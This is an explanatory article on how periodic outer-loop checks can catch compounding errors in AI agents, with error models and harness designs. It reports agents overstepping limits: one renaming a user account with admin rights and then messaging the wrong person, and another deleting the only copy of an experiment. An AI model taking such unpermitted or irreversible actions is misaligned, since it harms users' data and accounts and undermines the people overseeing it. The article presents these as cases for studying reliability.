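# Can outer-loop calibration correct low-level execution errors in AI agents?

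## What is outer-loop calibration, and which errors is it meant to correct?

An AI agent is a model, today usually a large language model, that pursues a task by repeatedly choosing an action and reading the result. People use agents to write software, fill in web forms, look things up and control robots, and a single task can take hundreds of actions. Small mistakes matter because later actions build on earlier ones. An agent that copies down the wrong file name in its tenth action may spend the next fifty working on the wrong file. When one error makes later errors or final failure more likely, this is called compounding.

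Outer-loop calibration is one proposed remedy, in which a slower process interrupts the fast cycle of single actions from time to time, compares the work so far with the goal, and changes the plan if the work has drifted from that goal. "Calibration" here means bringing execution back in line with the goal. In statistics, the word instead describes how well a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often events occur.

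### The fast loop and the slow one

*VReAct* (2026), a paper on verification in agents, defines an agent as "a language model in a control loop" that receives a goal, calls tools and continues until it decides it has finished. In each turn of this inner loop, the model reads the goal and the record so far and picks an action, such as a search, a click or a command. Software executes the action and adds the result, called the observation, to the record before the model chooses again. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) writes the choice as *a*ₜ₊₁ ~ π(· | *g*, τₜ), where *g* is the goal, τₜ is the trace (every observation, action and recorded piece of reasoning up to step *t*) and π is the agent's policy, its rule for picking actions. Because the trace is an input to every later choice, a false belief that enters it at step 3 can still affect what the agent does at step 30.

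The model by itself only produces text, and the harness is the software that turns that text into actions. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long tasks, defines the harness to include the control loop, the sandbox in which tools run, the memory, the logic for retries and recovery, and the coordination of any helper agents. Some researchers count the harness as part of the agent, but the survey keeps the two separate, which is more useful for telling whether a correction came from the model or the harness.

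A good deal of checking already happens inside the inner loop. In the blog post *Agents* (2026), Philipp Schmid contrasts two agents that receive the same request to fix a failing test. One edits the file and reports that it is done. The other edits, runs the tests, sees a failure, fixes it and runs them again before answering. Both run on the same hard-coded loop, and only the model's choices differ. Agents also catch many slips unaided: Duan and colleagues annotated 1,403 errors in 1,259 runs on desktop and web tasks, and the agents themselves resolved 725 of them. (The models were of the generation of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, which newer ones have since replaced.)

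When the agent does not resolve an error, no outside component in the plain loop can reject the output, as *VReAct* points out. Plans can also change without review. *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (2026) describes an agent that looks for a login bug, reads two files, writes a fix, runs the tests, and then switches to a different fix. The agent changes its plan without formally diagnosing why the first fix failed, and the harness keeps no record of the change.

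The outer loop is a slower cycle that reviews the agent's progress against a reference, which is a statement of the goal and its constraints. After each review, it can leave the plan alone, revise it or stop the run. The check interval is the number of inner-loop steps between reviews. The reviewer may be the same model with different instructions, a critic (a separate model instance that reports defects), a program such as a test suite, or a person.

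*State-Centric Decision Process* (2026) describes a compact version of outer-loop calibration. The agent first writes its plan as a sequence of states to reach. After each action, a validation step compares the environment's response with the next state in the plan. If they do not match, the agent retries the same target and leaves the rest of the plan unchanged. It replaces the remaining plan only after a fixed number of consecutive failures, starting the new plan from its current state. This keeps a single failed action from disrupting a good plan, but the agent never replans if every step of a bad plan succeeds.

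This arrangement derives from cascade control, in which a slow controller sets the target for a fast one. In Caltech's *Vectored thrust aircraft*, a teaching example, the inner loop controls the aircraft's roll angle and the outer loop controls its sideways position. The design works only if the inner loop settles faster than the outer loop acts; otherwise the two can destabilise each other. APMonitor's *Quiz on Feedforward and Cascade Control* gives the minimum as three times as fast, and Washington University in St. Louis' *Five Rules* gives it as five. These ratios do not apply to a language model, which has no settling time in this sense. The outer loop still needs to wait, because a reviewer who changes the plan before seeing the result of the last action is reacting to noise.

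Outer-loop calibration takes place within a single attempt at a task, while the agent can still correct its mistakes. Schmid uses "outer loop" differently, to mean learning across turns and sessions, where an agent keeps notes, rules files or written skills so that it doesn't repeat mistakes in later tasks.

### Faults, errors and failures

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) applies the distinction between faults, errors and failures, which comes from dependable computing, to AI agents. A fault is a possible cause of an error. An error is a deviation in state, which includes the agent's beliefs as well as files and accounts. A failure is a violation of what the system was supposed to deliver. An error doesn't always become a failure, because an agent can send a malformed command, read the error message and send a correct one. An agent can also give a correct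 final answer and still fail on safety, for example by disclosing private data along the way. An outer loop mostly acts after an error has occurred and before it becomes a failure.

The everyday phrase "execution error" is looser, covering a wrong action or a misread result in carrying out a plan that may be sound. Duan and colleagues give an example of a wrong action, or slip. An agent looking up flights on the Delta Air Lines website selected the browser's address bar instead of the departure field at step 3 and typed "SEA" into it at step 4. The agent recognised the problem at step 5, and by step 8 it had reopened the site to resume the query. Slips like this tend to show up quickly because the next screen looks wrong.

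A misread observation is harder to catch. The agent received the right information but misunderstood or dropped it, and everything it does afterwards is consistent with the misreading. Wang and colleagues mention a simulated vending business in which runs derailed over misread delivery schedules. Someone has to go back to the schedule to find such an error, because comparing the agent's latest order with its own notes will not expose it. The same holds for fabrication, where the agent asserts a fact or result it never observed.

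If the plan is faulty, an agent can carry out every action correctly and still not reach the goal. Wang and colleagues call it a decision fault when the agent had adequate information and chose wrongly. Retrying the actions doesn't help in this case, and neither does checking only whether the agent is following its plan, because the plan itself has to be compared with the goal.

Even that comparison fails when the goal itself is wrong. If the user's brief is wrong or incomplete in a way the agent could not have known, an outer loop that uses the brief as its reference will steer the work closer to the wrong target. A similar problem occurs when the brief is correct but is passed on incorrectly. Wang and colleagues found teams of agents in which a manager model passed on a garbled or substituted task description, so the agents that produced the answer never received the real question. A reviewer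 with the same description would have approved their work. Another problem is goal drift, a gradual change during a run in the objective an agent actually pursues. A check can detect it only if the check's reference has not drifted too.

### The four tasks of a check

A check has to observe the state of the work, compare it with the reference, locate the fault and repair the damage.

Which errors a reviewer catches depends partly on where it looks. Duan and colleagues define an error detector *D*(*g*, τₜ) that takes the goal *g* and the trace τₜ, and returns 1 if it flags an error at step *t* and 0 otherwise. If the agent never opened the page on which its mistake is visible, the trace contains no sign of the mistake, and a reviewer who reads only the trace will miss it too. The reviewer can instead inspect the files, the database or the screen afresh, but this takes extra actions.

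To check an agent's work, a reviewer needs a sufficiently complete description of the task to compare it against. Wang and colleagues specify a task by the outcome that must hold at the end, the conditions that must hold throughout, the actions the agent may take, and the budget. A reviewer who knows only the required outcome cannot object to a forbidden shortcut that reaches it. Two rates measure how well a check performs this comparison. The detection rate is the share of faulty stretches of work that the check flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of sound stretches that it wrongly flags. Neither rate is very informative alone, since a check that flags everything has a perfect detection rate.

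Locating the fault is a separate task because a mistake often becomes visible somewhere other than where it began. A failing test may result from bad code, a bad test, or a requirement that the agent misread an hour earlier.

Repair means removing the wrong belief, plan or change in the world that the error left behind, so stopping alone is not enough. In the robot harness of the *Auriga Technical Report* (2026), a gate monitors each stage of a movement and halts it at the first stage that deviates too far. This keeps the error out of the later stages but does not correct the motion. Afterwards, the model diagnoses the error by comparing the result with what it intended and forming a hypothesis about the cause. Rollback, which restores an earlier saved state and continues from there, repairs only what that state contains and cannot undo outside effects such as a sent message.

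Any of the four can fail while the others work. A reviewer may read the right screen but have the wrong brief, notice that progress has stopped but blame the wrong step, or find the false belief but lack the permissions to undo its effects. Agents can also recover with no visible diagnosis. Of the 725 errors that agents resolved themselves in the data of Duan and colleagues, 172 had no identifiable moment when the agent recognized the error. In one of their examples, an agent already knows that one product is over budget and another meets every requirement, but it keeps switching between the two product pages before it picks the right one. A single success rate for "self-correction" therefore mixes several abilities, and a high detection rate is not evidence that errors get repaired.

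### The "Alex Turner" run

One real run illustrates these distinctions. In *TheAgentCompany*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2024) built a simulated software company with a code host, a file store, a project tracker and a chat platform on which language models play the colleagues. Wang and colleagues use one of the released runs as the worked example in a wider study of failed runs. The agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner, over the company chat, where a code repository was, then copy the repository and start a server from it.

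The agent, logged into the chat as an administrator, opened the user administration page and renamed its own account to "Alex Turner". It then sent its question, addressed to Alex, to a different colleague. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting for a reply. The run lasted 22 minutes and 98 agent actions, and it ended with nothing copied, no server and the account still renamed. The agent changed the outside world only twice, through the new name and the misdirected message. Two observations in the log showed evidence of the mistake, but nobody flagged it and no response followed.

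Xu and colleagues describe what appears to be the same episode slightly differently. They report that the agent could not find the right person on the chat platform and renamed "another user" as a shortcut. The discrepancy would matter to anyone undoing the change, who would need to know which account to restore. The episode is a single run from a benchmark on which the best model Xu and colleagues tested finished 30% of the tasks, so it illustrates how this error can happen but not how often current agents make it. Whether a check would have saved the run can only be judged from the log, since Wang and colleagues did not re-run agents with controls in place.

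Wang and colleagues trace the episode to the agent's decision to rename an account instead of searching the directory. By the distinctions above, this was a faulty plan rather than a slip, because the rename worked exactly as the agent intended. A reviewer looking for failed actions would therefore have found none. The best time to check was before the rename, when there was nothing to repair. A reviewer with a list of permitted actions would have stopped the rename at that point, because changes to the user directory were outside the task.

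After the rename but before the agent sent the message, the error would still have been easy to repair, because an administrator can change a name back. To catch it, the reviewer would have had to check in the directory whether the account called Alex Turner belonged to Alex Turner. Once the message had gone out, comparing its recipient with the person named in the task would have exposed the second mistake, but the repair would have taken more work. The agent needed to drop its belief that it had asked Alex, find the real Alex, and perhaps explain the message to the colleague who had received it.

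The waiting was the easiest part to notice. A check every twenty actions would have run about four times during those 81 turns, and each time the reviewer would have found no repository, no server and the same status report. But the waiting was only a symptom. A reviewer who noticed only the missing reply might well have told the agent to send a reminder, which would have gone to the same wrong person. To get the task moving, the reviewer had to see that the agent had written to the wrong person, and to put everything right, the reviewer also had to trace that mistake back to the rename.

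Rolling back the agent's own state to the moment before the rename would have removed the false belief, but the chat server would have kept the new name. Even if the restored agent searched the directory properly, it could find the account it had renamed "Alex Turner" and write to it. A check at the very end, too late to finish the task, could still have helped the agent stop safely. Wang and colleagues count a run as safely terminated if the agent abstains or hands over to a person in a way the task allows. To be useful, a handover would have had to mention the renamed account.

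## How do small errors compound, and what can checks achieve in principle?

In the "Alex Turner" run, one bad early decision spoiled everything after it. A much simpler model helps show what periodic checks could do for agents in general. In this model, errors occur at random, and a single error ruins the task.

### Independent errors and the half-life

Suppose a task takes *n* steps, and the agent gets each step wrong with probability *p* and never corrects a mistake. If errors at different steps are independent, the agent finishes without any error with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1% per step, that probability is 90% over 10 steps, 37% over 100 steps and about 1 in 23,000 over 1,000 steps.

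*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) solves this formula for the longest task an agent can complete at a chosen success rate *s*, which is ln(*s*) / ln(1 − *p*) steps. For a 50% chance of success, that is 69 steps at an error rate of 1% per step and 693 steps at 0.1%. A gain of 0.9 percentage points in per-step accuracy therefore makes a task ten times as long feasible.

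Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same idea to data from METR, a research organisation that had run AI agents on 170 tasks, mostly in software. METR measured each task's length by the time a human needs to complete it. Ord assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of that human time, which survival analysis calls a constant hazard rate. Under this assumption, an agent's success rate falls exponentially as tasks get longer, and each agent has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The exponential curve fitted the data about as well as METR's own curve.

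Under this model, doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. For 80% reliability, tasks can be only about a third as long as the half-life, and for 99% reliability, about a seventieth as long. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in the data, had a half-life of 59 minutes. The model predicts 80% reliability on tasks of 19 minutes, while METR's estimate was 15 minutes.

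Ord took the fit as a hint that long tasks are chains of subtasks in which any one failure fails the whole task, and that the agents of the time were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes. Humans did better on long tasks than a constant hazard predicts. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant hazard would imply 6% at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at going back to fix failed subtasks, which is also what an outer loop is supposed to do. Ord's other explanation was that the human curve averages over people of different ability.

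In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (4 February 2026), Ord dropped the assumption of a constant hazard rate. Gus Hamilton had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, exp(−(*t*/λ)ᵏ), whose extra parameter *k* lets the hazard change with time. The hazard is constant when *k* is 1 and falls over time when *k* is lower. Hamilton found values of about 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for humans. Taken literally, the value for agents would mean that an agent becomes less likely to fail the further it gets into a task.

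*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proved that curves of success against task length cannot show that the hazard falls during a task. Tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, and nearly all the successes on very long tasks come from the easy ones, which flattens the average curve. Zhao simulated tasks of mixed difficulty, each with a constant hazard, and a Weibull fit gave a shape parameter of 0.53, which looks like a falling hazard. Even a hazard that rises during each task can produce the same curve.

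Zhao gave two small open models chains of simple arithmetic in which each result feeds into the next. The first half of each 48-step chain also served as a separate 24-step task. In one experiment, Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in 573 of 800 when another 24 steps followed. The longer lists of numbers in the prompt accounted for the largest part of such gaps. Errors also came faster in the second half of the long chains. The share of runs still correct at step 48 was about 50 percentage points below the lowest value possible if the chance of a first error at each step had stayed constant or fallen. The task is artificial, but the results show that an agent's error rate per step can depend on how much work it has been given and how far along it is.

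The kinds of errors agents make also change as tasks get longer. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) built web, operating-system, database and robot tasks that required progressively more steps, and collected more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 variants and Claude models. Faulty sub-plans and forgotten constraints caused a larger share of the failures in longer tasks. A single *p* measured on short tasks therefore does not reliably predict performance on long ones.

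### How one error leads to the next

Robotics researchers studied compounding errors before language-model agents existed. In imitation learning, a program learns to act by copying an expert's recorded choices. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the number of mistakes the program makes can grow with the square of the task's length. The program has a small probability ε of choosing wrongly in situations the expert visited. But its first mistake may lead to a situation the expert never encountered, such as a car halfway off the road. Because its training didn't cover that situation, it may keep choosing wrongly until the task ends.

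The bound follows from adding up the expected damage from a first mistake at each step. In a task of *T* steps, the first mistake happens at any given step with probability at most ε and can spoil at most *T* steps, so the total is at most *T*²ε wrong steps on average. For example, with ε = 0.001 and 100 steps, independent errors produce 0.1 wrong steps on average. If the first error spoils every step after it, the average is 4.9. Over 200 steps the averages are 0.2 and 18.8, so doubling the length doubles the first and almost quadruples the second.

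This is a worst case, although some problems do reach it. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) proposes a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The learner first trains on an expert's demonstrations. It then acts on its own, and the expert labels every situation it reaches with the action the expert would have taken. The learner adds these examples to the earlier ones, trains again on the whole collection, and repeats the cycle, so it learns what to do in the situations that its own mistakes lead to.

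With DAgger, the extra cost is at most about *uT*ε, where *u* is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert could recover within a few steps, *u* is a small constant and the extra cost grows only in proportion to the length of the task. If a wrong action can ruin the rest of the task even with the expert in charge, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the guarantee is no better than before. DAgger works during training, so it improves the inner loop but doesn't check the agent while it runs. An outer loop, too, can only help if it is possible to recover from the error.

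*Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) points out that, for a language-model agent, the unfamiliar situation includes the whole trace as well as the state of its files. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) adapts DAgger to this setting. Each run mixes turns from a small model and a stronger teacher, and the teacher's choice is recorded at every turn. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, a model with 8 billion parameters trained this way solved 29.8%, against 26.2% with the best competing training method. A model half that size gained a similar amount. In situations the smaller model reached on its own, its choices also stayed closer to the teacher's than after ordinary imitation.

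Sinha and colleagues tested whether mistakes in the history cause further mistakes, using a task that needs no planning. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns numbers to common words. Each turn names one word, and the model has to look up its number and add it to a running total. All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. Yet even for Qwen3-32B, the best model in this test, the share of runs without a mistake fell below half within 15 turns. Accuracy on single turns also declined, even though a turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, whether or not that total was correct.

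The growing length of the text, rather than the model's earlier errors, could have caused the decline. To separate the two causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with invented ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. Models with more than 200 billion parameters stayed almost perfect when the history had no errors, but their accuracy fell as the share of errors rose. They call this effect self-conditioning. The experiment is good evidence that earlier errors cause later ones, because the researchers controlled how many errors each history contained.

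The effect did not occur in Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering, which kept their accuracy even when every past answer was wrong. For models that did not reason first, removing the history from the prompt helped, while instructing them to verify their answers helped only partly. Agents now mostly run on reasoning models, so this effect probably matters less than it did in 2025. But errors also persist outside the text. An agent that has edited the wrong file is still working in a project with a bad edit, however carefully it reasons about the next step.

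Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, measured how often one error follows another in real runs. Annotators labelled each step of runs on software issues and on computer-use tasks in a terminal. They counted a step as wrong if the agent committed to a decision that was wrong given the evidence it had and that led away from any solution. In software engineering, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In computer use, the rates were 5.3% and 58.1%.

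These rates give a model with two states, "last step correct" and "last step wrong". Let *a* be the chance of a wrong step after a correct one, *b* the chance after a wrong one, and *w* the long-run share of wrong steps. In the long run, the agent enters the wrong state as often as it leaves it, so (1 − *w*)*a* = *w*(1 − *b*), which gives *w* = *a* / (*a* + 1 − *b*). For software engineering this is 0.030 / 0.626, or about 5% of steps. For computer use it is 0.053 / 0.472, or about 11%.

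A streak of wrong steps lasts 1 / (1 − *b*) steps on average, which is 1.7 in software engineering and 2.4 in computer use. Because errors come in streaks, they are concentrated in fewer runs. In the two-state model, 43% of software runs of average length (28 steps) have no errors, compared with 25% if the same 5% of wrong steps occurred independently. An agent can end a streak without repairing the damage. Most runs with a mistake still failed, even though their later steps were often correct in themselves.

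*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), a study of agents in production decision-making, reports that first errors came early and that accuracy per step never recovered afterward. The study compares such errors to absorbing states, which a process enters and never leaves. In the two-state model, this means *b* = 1, and only the timing of the first error matters.

The jump from 3% to 40% does not prove that one wrong step causes the next, because some runs are harder than others. Suppose that 95% of runs have a 2% chance of error at every step, that the other 5% have a 50% chance, and that no step affects any other. Across all these runs, the chance of error is 3.3% after a correct step and 29% after a wrong one. Both effects are probably present in real runs, and the two call for different remedies. Removing the first error prevents others if errors spread, but if the task is too hard for the agent,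 trying again is likely to fail in the same way.

### What periodic checks can achieve

Suppose the independent-error model includes a reviewer who inspects the work after every 10 steps of a 100-step task, with an error rate of 1% per step. Each ten-step stretch is error-free with probability *q* = 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.904. The reviewer flags a faulty stretch with probability *d*, the detection rate, and for now never flags an error-free one. The agent redoes a flagged stretch from its start until the reviewer passes it, and each attempt is independent of the earlier ones.

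An attempt can be sound, with probability *q*. It can be faulty and slip through, with probability (1 − *q*)(1 − *d*). Otherwise the reviewer flags it and the agent starts the stretch again. The agent moves on only in the first two cases, so the probability that an accepted stretch is sound is

*q* / (*q* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *d*)).

With a detection rate of 0.9, each accepted stretch is sound with probability 0.904 / 0.914, or 0.9895. All ten stretches have to be sound, so the whole task succeeds with probability 0.9895¹⁰, or 90%, compared with 37% without checks. With a detection rate of 0.3, each accepted stretch is sound with probability 0.931, and the task succeeds only 49% of the time. With a single check at the end, all 100 steps form one stretch with *q* = 0.366, and a detection rate of 0.9 gives a success rate of 85%.

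| When the reviewer checks | Detection rate 0.3 | Detection rate 0.6 | Detection rate 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After every step | 49% | 67% | 90% |
| After every 10 steps | 49% | 66% | 90% |
| After every 50 steps | 47% | 63% | 88% |
| Once, at the end | 45% | 59% | 85% |

In this model, the detection rate matters far more than the check interval. Replacing one check at the end with a hundred checks along the way adds about five percentage points when the detection rate is 0.9. Raising the detection rate from 0.3 to 0.9 adds at least 40 points at any interval.

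More frequent checks do not reduce the share of faults that get through. If a reviewer catches a share *d* of faults, a task of *n* steps is about as risky as an unchecked task of (1 − *d*)*n* steps. The probability of success can therefore never exceed (1 − *p*)⁽¹⁻ᵈ⁾ⁿ, where *p* is the chance of a fault at each step, however often the reviewer checks. A 100-step task is about as risky as an unchecked task of 10 steps if the detection rate is 0.9, and of 70 steps if it is 0.3. Frequent checks mainly save work here, because the agent has less to redo each time.

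Measured rates for agents that check their own work are closer to the pessimistic end. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) examined ten agents on terminal tasks, after each had produced a complete solution. On average, the agents detected 61% of wrong solutions and repaired 49% of those they detected. Multiplying the two averages suggests that they fixed roughly 30% of wrong solutions. In the model, detection always leads to a fresh attempt, so *d* should be compared with this 30%, not the 61%.

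### What happens when the assumptions fail

The model is too pessimistic in treating every error as fatal unless a reviewer catches it. In the runs that Duan and colleagues annotated, agents resolved about half of their errors themselves. If that halves the effective error rate to 0.5%, the success rate over 100 steps rises from 37% to 61% without a reviewer, and from 90% to 95% with a reviewer who checks every ten steps and catches 90% of errors. But the errors that agents don't resolve may also be harder for a reviewer to detect.

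The model also allows unlimited redos. If the agent can redo each stretch only once, ten-step checks with a detection rate of 0.9 still give an 84% success rate, but the rate for a single check at the end drops from 85% to 57%. This is because a second attempt at all 100 steps is no more likely to succeed than the first, while redoing ten steps usually works. When redos are limited, the interval between checks therefore matters much more than it does in the table.

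When a reviewer flags sound work, the harm depends on what the agent does next, and it is small if the agent just repeats the stretch. With ten-step checks and a false alarm rate of 20%, the agent succeeds 88% of the time instead of 90% and takes about a quarter more steps. Checks help only if the reviewer flags faulty stretches more often than sound ones. If the two rates are equal, success falls back to 37%, the rate without checks.

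False alarms do more harm if the agent responds by changing work that was correct. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) gives a formula for a check after every step. In the notation used here, the probability that a step ends up correct is (1 − *p*)(1 − *fh*) + *pdr*, where *f* is the false alarm rate, *h* the chance that a needless correction breaks a sound step, and *r* the chance that the agent fixes an error the check has found. Suppose the check finds 90% of errors and the agent fixes half of those. If the check also flags 5% of sound steps, and one in ten of the needless corrections does damage, the probability of a correct step falls from 0.99 to 0.98955. Over 100 steps, success falls from 37% to 35%, so the agent would do better without the check. With 99 sound steps for every faulty one, even rare damage to sound steps can outweigh the repairs, and the more reliable the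 agent is, the rarer harmful false alarms must be for the check to help.

Redoing a step gives an independent chance of success only if the cause of the error was random. An agent that misunderstands an instruction will probably misunderstand it again. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which repeated runs of the same agent on the same task all had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. If half of the errors in the 100-step example recur on every attempt, the success rate is only 61% even with perfect detection, and about 58% with checks every ten steps that have a detection rate of 0.9.

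In Wang and colleagues' study of 95 failed runs, a language model judged that restoring the agent's earlier state would have been enough in 35 of them. In 56, it judged that the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. Repeated alarms on the same stretch of work are still useful, because they show that something other than bad luck is wrong. An agent that keeps retrying without changing anything will eventually get its faulty work accepted, since even a good reviewer sometimes misses a fault. After a few failed attempts, the agent needs a new plan, more information or help from someone else.

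The table assumes that the reviewer is as good at finding a fault after 100 steps as after ten. But later work can bury a mistake, and in 84% of the failed runs that Rahman and colleagues examined, the last step looked correct. If the detection rate is 0.9 after ten steps but only 0.5 at the end, the single final check gives 54% instead of 85%, while ten-step checks still give 90%. The interval between checks then matters a great deal. Where the reviewer looks also matters. In the two-state model, the latest step at any point in a run is correct about 95% of the time in software engineering and 89% in computer use, so a reviewer who reads only that step will usually find nothing wrong, even if an earlier mistake has already made failure certain.

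The more an error spreads, the bigger a late repair becomes, because the agent has to undo everything that depends on the mistake. But some faults become easier to notice with time, as in the "Alex Turner" run. Later checks can also raise the success rate if the reviewer goes back over old work. If two checks for the same fault were independent, a reviewer with a 30% chance of detecting it on each check would find it 51% of the time. However, a reviewer who missed a fault for lack of information is likely to miss it again.

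In the extreme case, an early mistake leaves no later sign. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) analyses a family of tasks with this property, in which the agent cannot take back a decision. Without feedback on whether each decision is correct, the agent can only query the model several times before committing. To keep the probability of failure over *n* stages below δ, the total number of queries has to grow in proportion to *n* log(*n*/δ), so each decision takes more queries as the task gets longer. A perfect check at every stage removes the logarithmic factor. A check at the end cannot replace the checks at each stage, because it would find no sign of the earlier mistake.

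**Irreversible actions.** Some errors do damage that redoing the step cannot undo. If one error in ten is irreversible, perfect detection afterwards gives a success rate of at most 90% in the 100-step example, and ten-step checks with a detection rate of 0.9 give about 82%. Rahman and colleagues describe an agent that ran out of disk space and deleted a directory containing the only copy of a long-running experiment, in a run that the benchmark scored as solved. Checking every ten steps instead of every fifty would not have restored the files. For such actions *u* is large, because even an expert could not recover from the mistake, and the check has to come before the action, whenever it occurs in the run.

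## How do agent systems build the outer loop?

An outer loop needs rules for when it starts, what it reads and what it may change. In the model of the 100-step task, a reviewer checked the work after a fixed number of steps, and the agent redid whatever the reviewer flagged. Most working systems instead start a review after an event, such as a run of failed attempts, the end of a subtask or the agent's claim that the task is finished.

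### Replanning when progress stalls

*Magentic-One* (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system from Microsoft with an explicit inner and outer loop. The system has five agents. One of them, the Orchestrator, runs both loops and gives instructions to the other four, which control a web browser, read files, write code and run that code.

When a task arrives, the Orchestrator starts the outer loop by writing a task ledger, which lists the facts it has, facts to look up, facts to work out and educated guesses. Because the ledger labels the guesses, the agents can use the model's uncertain recall without treating it as established. The Orchestrator then adds a plan in ordinary language and assigns each step to a worker. The plan is a hint that the agents don't have to follow exactly.

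In the inner loop, the Orchestrator fills in a progress ledger before each action by answering five questions:

- Is the request fully satisfied?
- Is the team repeating itself?
- Is it making progress?
- Which agent should act next?
- What should that agent do?

If the team is repeating itself or not making progress, the Orchestrator adds one to a stall counter. In the experiments, the third stall returned control to the outer loop. There the Orchestrator considers what may have gone wrong, what it has learned and what to do differently. It then updates the task ledger, revises the plan and restarts the inner loop.

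All the agents clear their contexts (the text they work from) after each change of plan. This removes failed attempts from the contexts, but a false statement in the task ledger remains unless the Orchestrator corrects it. Like a rollback, clearing the contexts does not undo effects outside the system.

The stall counter responds to a lack of progress, so it can miss errors that look like progress. In the "Alex Turner" run, it would probably have reacted to the long wait but not to the renamed account. The Orchestrator also judges for itself whether the task is complete. Fourney and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the problems in their logs. The most common was agents repeating unproductive actions, followed by accepting work without enough verification.

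An agent's persistence can also do damage. During development, a configuration mistake kept the agents from logging in to a test website. They tried to log in so many times that the site suspended the account, and then they tried to reset the password.

### Checking each subgoal

A planner can also check the work while it still seems to be going well. *C-World* (Xi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) does this in a test environment with 5,571 tools. Before the work starts, the planner breaks the task into a graph of subgoals. An actor then chooses and calls tools. The planner compares the results with the current subgoal, marks that subgoal complete or pending, and sends corrective feedback if the actor has strayed or stalled. The run ends when every subgoal is complete, when it reaches the turn limit, or when the actor repeatedly does nothing.

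The planner first intervenes after the actor's opening turn, which took between 11 and 33 steps on average, depending on the model. The same model plays both roles, so if it misunderstood the task when it wrote the subgoals, it will check the actor's work against the same misunderstanding.

AdaPlanner, which Sun and colleagues introduced in 2023, checked the agent's progress against predictions in its plan. The model wrote the plan as a short program with assertions about what the agent should observe after an action, such as that it is holding a mug after picking one up. If the observation matched, the agent extracted any details that later steps needed and carried on. If an assertion failed, the model revised the plan and resumed from that point instead of starting over. These checks take little compute, but they cover only what the plan predicts, so an agent that picks up the wrong mug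 still passes a check that it is holding a mug.

### Keeping errors out of the next subtask

An agent that does a whole task in one context carries its incorrect assumptions and failed attempts into every later step. Task-decoupled planning, a 2026 design, gives each subgoal its own context. A supervisor arranges the subgoals in a graph, and the planner and executor receive only the information relevant to the current subgoal. If something goes wrong, they replan that subgoal without changing the others.

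*OneDayAgent* (Zheng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that separates subtasks in a similar way. The harness handles everyday requests, such as researching a topic and then editing a slide deck, by splitting each request into at most six subtasks. Each subtask receives the answers and files from earlier subtasks, but not the full record of how the agent produced them. If a subtask fails, the agent can try it twice more.

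The outer check comes only after the last subtask, when the model has assembled the final product. A verifier compares this product with the original request, the subtask answers and the attached files. If it finds a defect, a repair stage revises the faulty part without restarting the subtasks, and the verifier checks the product again. The harness allows up to three repair attempts. In one run, the agent collected text and an image for a presentation but got a file error when it tried to edit the slides. The verifier detected that the presentation was missing, and the repair stage produced it from the collected material.

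Giving each subtask a separate context keeps out the clutter of earlier work, but a wrong answer can still pass from one subtask to the next. If the first subtask returns the wrong date for an event, the second receives that date without most of the evidence that might have exposed the mistake. In OneDayAgent, the verifier sees the date only at the end, when several other parts of the product may depend on it.

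### Recording only verified progress

Two other harnesses from 2026 place a check between finishing a subtask and recording it as done. In the first, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *LongHorizon-Harness*, divide each round of work among a manager, an executor and an auditor:

1. The manager reads the original task, the record of progress and the earlier audit reports. It has no access to the computer itself. It writes a contract for one subtask, which states the goal, the criteria for accepting the work and the limits on what the executor may do.
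2. The executor starts with a fresh context, carries out the contract within 30 minutes and writes a report. The harness discards the rest of its transcript.
3. The auditor also starts fresh. It reads the contract and the report, then inspects the files, programs or screen for itself. It may not change the work, and if it does, its report cannot count as proof of completion.
4. The manager updates the record from the audit. It then issues another contract, declares the task finished, reports that it is blocked or asks the user for help.

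The outer loop therefore runs after every subtask, whether or not anything looks wrong, for up to 25 rounds. The executor's claim of success never changes the record. This addresses the wrong-date problem if the auditor can find the right date.

In one published case, a dialog box in Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic, was not responding. An ordinary agent recognised this but kept returning to the dialog for more than 400 steps and scored 0.59 on the task. With the harness, the manager recorded the failed interaction and the evidence that was still missing. Later executors looked for that evidence directly, and the score rose to 0.92. The harness helped here by keeping a record of what had failed, rather than by catching a false claim of success.

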